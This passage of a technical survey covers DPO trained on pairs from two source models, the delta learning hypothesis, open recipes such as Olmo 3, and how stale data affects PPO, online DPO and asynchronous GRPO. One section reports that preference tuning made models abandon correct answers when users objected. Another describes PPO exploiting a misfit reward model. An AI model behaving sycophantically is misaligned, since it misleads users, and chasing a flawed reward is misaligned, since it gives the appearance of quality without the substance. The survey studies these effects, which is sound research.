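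An AI judge makes extra comparisons cheap, but training on them with DPO targets the optimum for the judge's reward. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that response length, formatting and the similarity between judge and generator can all influence judges. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another more often than that, though the tasks differ.

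### Measuring the mismatch

One way to measure how far a dataset is from the reference is to average the difference in log probability over its responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\mu(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The calculation needs the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, or under the whole mixture if the responses came from a pool of models. The second term, the log probability under the reference model, is not enough alone because any long response is improbable, even one that the reference model wrote. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log probability of −139.

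Ren and Sutherland's experiments provide part of this measurement. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log probability of preferred responses by about 40, which makes a typical one about 2 × 10^17 times as likely. The DPO paper's workaround, fine-tuning the reference model on preferred responses, can therefore bring that model much closer to the dataset. The rise alone doesn't give the remaining KL divergence, which also depends on the first term.

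Curci and colleagues measured a different mismatch, between the source of the chosen responses and the source of the rejected ones. Take any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as whether it uses bullet points. If the chosen model's responses have the feature with probability p_c and the rejected model's with probability p_r, and the two models generate independently, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

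$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With frequencies of 70% and 20%, for example, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. The bias can also be larger within a subject than in the whole dataset. If one model uses a marker more often in mathematics and the other more often in coding, the differences may cancel out across the dataset, but a policy can still exploit them in each subject.

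Response length shows how much this varies between pairs of models. The first row below describes the preference data for OLMo 2, an earlier open model. That data came from a pool of models and a judge. For the other rows, Curci and colleagues generated new responses to the same prompts and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
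| --- | --- | --- |
| Model pool and AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 48% | 0 |

Chosen and rejected responses of similar length can still differ in style. The team trained a classifier on the formatting of responses to school mathematics problems, using features such as bold text and hash marks but not length. For a pair of OLMo 2 models whose responses differed little in length, the classifier ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, picked to show how severe the problem can be, it did so 100% of the time.

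### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence that these departures can be harmless, or even useful. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already produces. In such cases, preference tuning should help, but supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses should not.

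The first test used only UltraFeedback responses from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DPO on pairs of these responses raised that model's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5 and fine-tuning lowered it to 56.1.

A second experiment replaced quality with something countable, the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model produced 5.9 on average.

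| Training | Headings after training |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The controls show that the direction of the difference caused the change. They also reveal a danger, because DPO extrapolated far beyond the pairs. The pairs showed only that three headings were better than two, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

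In the third experiment, the paired responses differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, generated the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, and a 3B model from the same family generated the rejected ones. DPO raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3. The gain was small, but none of the chosen responses came from a better model. Reversing the labels lowered the score from 63.9 to 63.2, and fine-tuning the 8B model on its own responses lowered it to 62.7.

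For the main test, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its fine-tuned 8B model but replaced all the preference pairs. A small model wrote every chosen response, the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one, and nobody judged the pairs. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the chosen model itself | Score after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
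| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original while using about 6% as much computation to generate responses. It also avoided GPT-4o annotation, which cost about $10,000 for the original. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave a similar score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on the 7B version of OLMo 2, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

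The team then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Scores after DPO rose with the quality gap between the paired models until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when they came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Despite a positive quality gap, pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse, and the log probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were better than the trained model's own.

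They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector θ of parameters, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the ideal vector. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it on average in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

If teacher θ_c is the more accurate one, this direction points partly towards the ideal vector, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The direction also contains some of the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. This seldom happens in high dimensions, where randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's. If the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student. But this result assumes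 that the teachers are drawn at random, given their accuracy. Real models from one family may share systematic errors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the same improvement in that case.

### What DPO learns when the source decides the label

Blank and colleagues identify the reward that best explains such labels. Write p_c for the distribution of responses from the chosen model and p_r for that of the rejected model. Given two texts but not their sources, the odds that y₁ is the chosen one are p_c(y₁)p_r(y₂) to p_c(y₂)p_r(y₁). This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with the reward log(p_c/p_r). Substituting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

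$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The Bradley–Terry premise therefore holds exactly, but the reward measures how typical a response is of one model compared with the other. DPO applies the difference between the two models to the reference model, rather than copying the model that produced the chosen responses, and it amplifies that difference when β is below 1.

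The earlier example shows how this can beat both models. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an average reward of 0.7. Suppose the chosen model's distribution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with an average reward of 0.6, and the rejected model's is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with an average of 0.3. With β = 1, DPO's optimum is about (0.27, 0.44, 0.29), with an average reward of 1.02. It still gives B a higher probability than C, as the reference does, because the chosen model is twice as likely as the rejected model to produce either response.

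The same formula can make a good policy worse. Suppose the chosen model is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the rejected one is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The chosen model has a higher average reward (0.8 versus 0.6) but gives the best response, C, less often. Starting from a reference of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), DPO with β = 1 lowers the average reward from 1.3 to 1.09.

### Unwanted differences between the two models

Blank and colleagues found that a policy can learn a difference between the models that is not visible in any single pair. They measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and then faced 11 kinds of objection. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

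About half of the preference data for that model pairs chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Yet only 4% of the full preference dataset is multi-turn conversations. The user makes a factual correction in 11 examples, and the model does not give up a correct answer in any of them.

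Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates, which is consistent with the implied reward. Six other preference losses, including IPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone had less than half the effect, so most of it depended on the contrast between the two teachers.

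Curci and colleagues report that preference pairs from only two models can also fail to improve benchmark scores. They trained the fine-tuned 1B version of OLMo 2 on its original preference data and, separately, on new responses to the same prompts from several pairs of models. The original data raised its average score by 4.80 points, while the new data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They also trained six other models with Qwen3-4B's responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones. Three got worse, and the rest improved little or not at all.

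The team attributes this to style. During training, the policies' implicit rewards ranked the pairs correctly about 27% more often with two sources than with the original data, even though benchmark scores were lower. This is some evidence for the style explanation, but a wide difference in quality would also make the labels easier to predict. The team did not remove the style differences and retrain, which would have been a more direct test.

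They increased the number of sources to nine without adding a judge. They divided the models into three tiers by benchmark score and, for each pair, took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. For Qwen2-1.5B, the gain rose from an average of 0.55 points with two-model pairs to 1.45, and for Gemma2-2B it rose from 0.82 to 2.00. It rose slightly for Qwen1.5-4B, from 0.15 to 0.54, and fell for Mistral-7B, from 0.14 to 0.06. The results remained well below those with the judged data, so the variety of sources accounts for only part of the difference.

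### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3 is a useful test of these ideas because its developers published their data and ablations. Their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes two versions of the model. Think writes out long reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks and AI judges.

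For Think, the team used 200,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. None of the responses came from the reference model, so the on-policy share is zero. The team chose this method partly because there were too few open reasoning models for a varied pool. On a development version of the 7B model, further fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3-32B scored 83.2 on the same tests, so this result supports delta learning in a case where the model that wrote the chosen responses was much stronger overall than the one being trained.

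According to Blank and colleagues, the Instruct data consist of 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen models with reasoning switched off, 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 open models judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs for longer conversations. Qwen or GPT models wrote the responses in the conversation pairs. So even if the pool included Olmo's own reference model, at most 48% of the pairs could contain an on-policy response.

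The team compared sources of pairs on a 7B development model, using nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

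Using better models to write the responses gave no improvement on its own, probably because the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar. Choosing worse rejected responses helped. Selecting extremes may exaggerate the preferences in theory, but here the benefit of stronger contrast outweighed any such harm. The two-model pairs also did well by themselves, whereas Curci and colleagues saw almost no average gain from a set of pairings that included the same two Qwen models. The trained models and settings differed, so the choice of generators can't fully explain the poor results.

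Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving once the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics benchmark were still improving at that point. The team therefore tuned the dataset size. They also limited the length difference in chat pairs to 100 tokens, because the chosen responses were often much longer. This lowered some scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

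DPO prepared the models for the final reinforcement-learning stage. For the 7B Think model, *Olmo 3* gives an average score of 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO, 71.9 with reinforcement learning instead, and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from a single run. For the 32B Instruct model, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 42.2% to 69.7% with DPO, then fell to 59.8% with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty, so it did not maximise J, and DPO was the only stage tied to a reference policy.

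Other developers have reused these pairs to train models that generated none of them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, on the Think pairs made for the 7B Olmo. DPO converged but left the model less accurate. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a dense model, so the team suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts, which it had configured for higher learning rates. With those mechanisms switched off, DPO on the same pairs improved helpfulness and response quality while preserving reasoning.

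Closed laboratories rarely disclose where their preference pairs come from or how many are on-policy, so these open recipes may not be typical of the largest commercial models.

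## Policy staleness in DPO and PPO

The staleness of a response is the number of updates between the policy that generated it and the policy being trained on it. Online DPO and PPO both train on stale responses whenever they make more than one update per batch, but staleness causes a different problem in each.

### How an old sample loses value

Old comparisons remain valid for DPO without any correction for age, because the likelihood that DPO maximises does not depend on how the pairs were chosen. Old and new pairs lead to the same optimum if the five premises of the derivation hold.

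However, old pairs are less informative about the responses the policy now gives. In the earlier coverage example, one response is rare under the reference but common under the optimal policy. Only about two of every 1,000 pairs from the reference compare that response with a different one, versus about 500 of every 1,000 from the optimal policy. Fresh pairs also tend to bring the DPO gradient closer to the gradient of J, as the pair formulas showed.

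Stale samples are a more basic problem for PPO because it estimates an average over the current policy's responses. Old samples bias that estimate unless the algorithm corrects for the policy that generated them, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose training moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), which raises the average reward from 0.7 to 1.35. Response B, with a reward of 1, is then above the old average but below the new one. Ignoring the KL penalty, an uncorrected update on old samples would raise B's logit, although the gradient for the current policy lowers it.

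Importance weighting removes this bias by multiplying each old sample's reward by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. An old sample of C gets a weight of 0.53/0.2, or 2.65, and one of A gets 0.18/0.5, or 0.36. The weighted average reward of the old samples is then 1.35, which matches the expected reward under the current policy.

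### PPO's probability ratio and clipping

PPO needs such a correction even on a single machine, because it reuses its data. It generates a batch of responses with a policy π_old, splits the batch into minibatches and makes one update on each, often passing over the batch several times. Only the first update is on-policy. With four passes over eight minibatches, the last of the 32 updates trains on responses generated 31 updates earlier.

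The ratio in PPO applies to one token at a time:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with stale data, gives the clipped objective that PPO shares with GRPO. For a token with advantage A, it is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is +1, the objective rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, where the token contributes no gradient. For an advantage of −1, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, for example to 0.7 with a positive advantage, the gradient remains and pushes it back.

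Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but updates on other tokens change the same network and can still carry the ratio past the limit. Clipping also reintroduces some bias, because it drops the gradient from tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot in the favoured direction, but it reduces the influence of extreme ratios on the update.

PPO's limits on each token's ratio can still allow a large change to build up over a response. Suppose the current policy gives every token of a 200-token response a log probability 0.01 higher than the old policy did. Each token's ratio is about 1.01, far from the limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the whole response is the product of the token ratios, exp(200 × 0.01), or about 7.4. Over 2,000 tokens, the same drift would give a ratio of almost 500 million. If each token's change is instead independently +0.01 or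 −0.01 with equal probability, the changes partly cancel, and the ratio for 200 tokens typically stays within about 15% of 1.

PPO's token ratio corrects for the current policy's probability of generating the next token, but not for its probability of generating the text before it. For the last token of the 200-token response, PPO uses a weight of 1.01, while an exact correction would use 7.4.

The exact correction has its own cost, which the effective sample size measures. For samples with weights w, it is

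$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Five equally weighted samples have an effective sample size of 5. With weights of 7.4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it falls to about 2.2, so the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as an average of two fresh samples. PPO avoids most of this noise in exchange for some bias.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues observed this loss of effective sample size on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use benchmarks. A few stale responses with very large weights dominated the updates, and a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients. Their method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to minimise variance. With these two changes, training was stable on responses 128 steps old.

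### The reward model also ages

PPO trains on fresh responses, but its reward model still becomes outdated. The reward model was trained on comparisons between the fine-tuned model's responses, yet it scores responses from a policy that keeps moving away from that model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the fitted reward is generally inconsistent after the first policy update, meaning that even unlimited comparisons from the fine-tuned model would not give the best available reward model for the current policy's responses.

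Their argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the true reward. The sampling distribution then determines which responses the model fits best, as it does in DPO when the policy class excludes the optimal policy. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 1, but the reward model can only give them rewards proportional to 0, 1 and 2. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, the fitted reward for C is about 2. PPO then moves probability from B to C, which raises the average fitted reward, although labellers would see no difference between the two responses. A reward model refitted to comparisons of B with C would give them nearly equal rewards. The age of the comparisons would not matter if the reward model could represent the true reward and the comparisons covered every response.

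New labels for the current policy's responses would solve the problem, but they are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons instead. If π₁ is the model that generated both responses, the exact weight for a pair is

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

The label probability cancels because labellers judge a given pair of responses the same way whichever policy generated it. The corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy and needs no new responses or labels.

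Exact weights for pairs are even noisier than those for single responses. If both responses are 200 tokens long and have drifted by 0.01 per token, the weight is 7.4², or about 55. Five pairs with weights of 55, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 1.15. The bound on the estimation error in Ackermann and colleagues' theorem also grows in proportion to the largest weight. One remedy they describe is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces noise but adds some bias. A power of 0.5 would reduce the weight of 55 to 7.4.

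Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the practical algorithm refits it only after a set number of updates. In tests on TL;DR summaries and a chatbot dataset, the resulting policies did significantly better than those from standard PPO and DPO. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the correction addresses one cause of inconsistency and doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimal policy.

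### Iterative and online DPO

DPO can collect new pairs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online version that uses a reward model as the judge. The procedure below adds an optional change of reference model.

1. Sample. For each prompt, generate two or more responses from the current policy.
2. Label. Ask a person or a judge model which response is better, or score them all with a reward model and pair the highest with the lowest.
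3. Update. Train on the new pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Refresh, optionally. Replace the reference with a copy of the current policy.
5. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

In the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, the policy generates new responses at every update. Iterative DPO repeats the same steps but makes many updates between one set of samples and the next. The number of updates between samples determines how stale the data becomes. In experiments reported in *Humanline* (2025), a paper on online preference training, each round uses 1,024 prompts and lasts 32 updates. The pairs are on-policy for the first update and 31 updates old for the last, with an average age of 15.5 updates.

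*Humanline* states that sampling at every step was slower, cost more and gave worse results. But its procedure reloads both the policy and the reference from the latest checkpoint at the start of each round. If shorter rounds also meant reloading them more often, the worse results would not show that fresher samples are harmful.

Refreshing the reference changes the objective from J, which penalises distance from the original model, to one that penalises distance from the last checkpoint. The refresh also resets the implicit reward to zero for every response, so preferences the policy has already learned no longer count towards fitting the labels. The changes accumulate with repeated refreshes, as Chen and colleagues' analysis showed.

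With the original reference, further training on an old pair stops changing the policy once the implicit reward matches the labellers' preferences. After the reference is refreshed, the same pair changes the policy again, even though the new reference already contains the pair's information.

### WPO: making old pairs resemble fresh ones

Online DPO needs a labeller throughout training. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is designed to get some of the benefit of fresh data from a fixed dataset by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce.

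Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) is derived from a thought experiment in which pairs are repeatedly sampled from the current policy and any that are not in the labelled dataset are discarded. In the long run, each labelled pair for a given prompt appears in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under the current policy. WPO therefore multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight for each response, and treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient.

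Whole-response probabilities vary too much to use directly, so WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.5 in one 200-token response and 0.4 in another, the second response is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ times as likely as the first, but its WPO weight is 0.8 times as large.

A second adjustment accounts for the policy's confidence. Some prompts allow many different wordings, so even a typical response from the policy has low token probabilities. By default, WPO divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, both get a factor of 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the factors are 1.10 and 0.12. The adjustment is meant to keep weights near 1 for responses that the policy could have generated.

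An exact importance weight divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model that generated it. WPO leaves out that division. Ackermann and colleagues show that its weighting therefore corrects exactly for the source model only if that model was uniform over all responses. Suppose two styles of response are equally likely under the current policy, but the dataset contains ten times as many examples of the first. An exact correction would give each example of the first style a tenth of the weight of an example of the second. WPO gives examples of both styles similar weights, so the first still dominates training.

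The geometric mean also makes WPO's weights much less responsive to policy drift. A log-probability drift of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens multiplies an exact weight by 7.4 and WPO's weight by 1.01, before the adjustment for confidence. The effective sample size therefore stays high, but the weighted data may remain far from on-policy. Unlike an exact correction, WPO can use public datasets whose original models are unavailable.

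Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. They also tested a hybrid setting that added responses from the policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | Data | Before training | DPO | WPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Other models | 9.5% | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Hybrid | 9.5% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
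| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Other models | 26.0% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hybrid | 26.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Reweighting helped in every case, but new responses helped more. For Mistral trained with DPO, switching to the hybrid data added 17.3 points, while switching to WPO without the hybrid data added 3.8. On MT-bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations scored out of ten, WPO and DPO differed by at most 0.04 points when the data came only from other models.

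Zhou and colleagues also found that fresh rejected responses mattered more than fresh preferred ones. This fits the squeezing effect, which is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely under the policy.

### Asynchronous RLHF

Fresh data are slow to produce because generating responses takes much longer than updating the model, and the longest response in a batch holds up the rest. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) study how much staleness training can tolerate in exchange for speed. Their system generates new responses while it trains on earlier ones, so neither process has to wait for the other. The data are therefore online but off-policy. Staleness is the number of policy iterations between the model that generated a sample and the model training on it.

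Online DPO was the most robust to stale data of the RLHF algorithms tested, and larger policies tolerated more staleness. In the final experiment, asynchronous training of Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions was 40% faster than a synchronous run and reached the same final performance. Further changes to save computation reduced performance.

The likelihood argument suggests that DPO is robust because a stale pair is still a valid comparison, while a stale PPO sample needs a ratio that is either noisy or only partly corrected. But robustness also depends on the loss. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports that its own objective, which can train on responses from any source, significantly outperformed asynchronous online DPO, even when online DPO used its freshest data. The paper attributes its effective off-policy training to mixing recent samples with older ones.

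*AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) compares two objectives for distillation, in which a small student model generates text and a larger teacher supplies probabilities for the tokens. The forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, and the reverse KL weights them by the student's. The reverse KL gave higher accuracy with fresh data, but its accuracy fell faster as staleness grew and eventually dropped below that of the forward KL. Objectives weighted by the current model, as in PPO, are more exposed to stale data.

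Kang and colleagues also found that, for the reverse KL, recomputing the learning signal under the current student worked better than keeping the old signal and clipping the ratio. A stored signal also becomes outdated in RLHF, because the log ratio in the KL penalty changes whenever the policy does, even if the reward stays fixed. However, their experiments tested distillation on mathematics problems, not preference training.

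### Asynchronous GRPO in 2026

Much of the recent work on staleness concerns GRPO, which drops PPO's value model and scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. This lengthens the wait, because no response's advantage can be computed until the whole group is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a cause of extra staleness in asynchronous systems.

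A common safeguard is to limit the age of the data. *DORA* (2026) describes a large asynchronous training system in which the current policy can be at most K versions ahead of the policy that generated the data. Correcting for the remaining lag requires probabilities from the version that generated the data, and *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that this version may no longer be available.

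#### Gradient alignment control

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with four levels of staleness. Training was stable with fresh data, but at lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates, reward and accuracy collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130, respectively.

They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. Successive gradients point in almost unrelated directions when the data is fresh, but become strongly aligned when it is stale, so several updates push the policy the same way and it overshoots. Their method, gradient alignment control (GAC), measures the cosine between each gradient and the previous one. It shrinks the component they share if they are moderately aligned, and skips the update if they are strongly aligned.

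The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. The last three columns use a lag of 16. "Best alternative" is the better of two earlier methods, M2PO and BAPO, which limit the influence of extreme probability ratios.

| Model | Fresh data | Stale GRPO | Best alternative | GAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
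| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

Without a correction, staleness lowers performance by 3.5 to 7.4 points, and GAC recovers nearly all of the loss. The two alternatives recover less, which suggests that extreme ratios aren't the only problem.

#### Collapse depends on lag and learning rate

A lag of 16 updates matters less if each update is small. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the lag and the size of the updates. Their system sends the current policy to the generating machines every S updates, so staleness grows from zero to S − 1 and then resets. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO without further corrections. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

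| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the interval S multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so doubling S requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep a run stable. The timing of a collapse depends on the learning rate and not on S, since the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every unstable run.

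The exact agreement on timing partly reflects coarse measurement. The team dated each collapse to the first collapsed policy sent to the generating machines. With S = 32 and the highest learning rate, this was the first policy sent after the starting model, so the collapse recorded at 32 could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. The main experiment also used one random seed per setting, although two more seeds at S = 32 gave the same times for the 3B model.

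A longer test supports the distinction between stable training and delayed collapse. At S = 32, the 3B model collapsed after 320 updates with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but survived about 1,400 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁸. Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, also collapsed after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, but with a constant twice as large. The constants must therefore be remeasured for each model and training setup.

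These results conflict with Xu and colleagues' in two ways. In the *GAC* experiments, greater staleness made collapse happen earlier, whereas here it didn't affect the timing. Under Song, Xu and colleagues' theory, the timing can depend on S if the drift hasn't yet reached its maximum speed, so the two experiments may cover different conditions. The results also differ on how well gradient alignment warns of collapse. At a lag of 16, Xu and colleagues saw alignment rise around step 80, long before the collapse at step 150. Near the stability boundary, Song, Xu and colleagues saw it stay low until shortly before collapse, so a low cosine doesn't show that a run is safe.

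#### Discarding samples that waited too long

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide a response's staleness into two parts. Generation staleness builds up while the model is writing the response, and waiting staleness builds up from then until the trainer uses it. If the pool of finished responses holds enough for eight updates, a new response waits about eight updates on average, even though a smaller pool would keep the trainer equally busy.

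The PACE method discards responses when the pool exceeds a target size. Discarding the oldest first would penalise long responses, which would tend to remove harder problems. PACE therefore counts staleness from waiting in full, but discounts staleness from generation if the updated policy still gives similar probabilities to the text written so far.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best evaluation within 300 steps. In the second task, the model can run code while it reasons.

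| Method | Qwen3-8B, one turn | Qwen3-4B, with code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| M2PO | 38.82% | 39.07% |
| PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

The average step took 97 seconds in synchronous training, 26 in unfiltered asynchronous training and 28 with PACE, so PACE kept most of the speedup. The paper's abstract reports an 18.7% gain over unfiltered training on the one-turn task at equal running time, but the table shows a gain of 4.95 points on that task and 18.67 points on the task with code.

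PACE even beats synchronous training on the second task. Staleness does not obviously explain this, so the filtering may help in some other way, or the difference may be partly chance. Because the experiments report each run's best evaluation within 300 steps, they hide any later decline and do not show whether training would have remained stable.

#### How much staleness is too much?

No single lag separates safe from unsafe training. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, using responses at most 10 policy versions old. GRPO's score peaked at 0.665 at step 3 and fell to 0.237 by step 6. P3O, the paper's alternative based on effective sample size, fell from 0.651 to 0.438 by step 7, so using effective sample size did not prevent an early drop in this test. GRPO led in the middle of training and P3O led at the end.

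However, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method for off-policy data matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, and needed fewer samples. This and the 128-step result from *Stable Asynchrony* suggest that the algorithm and its learning rate matter at least as much as the age of the data.

### From verifiable rewards to preferences

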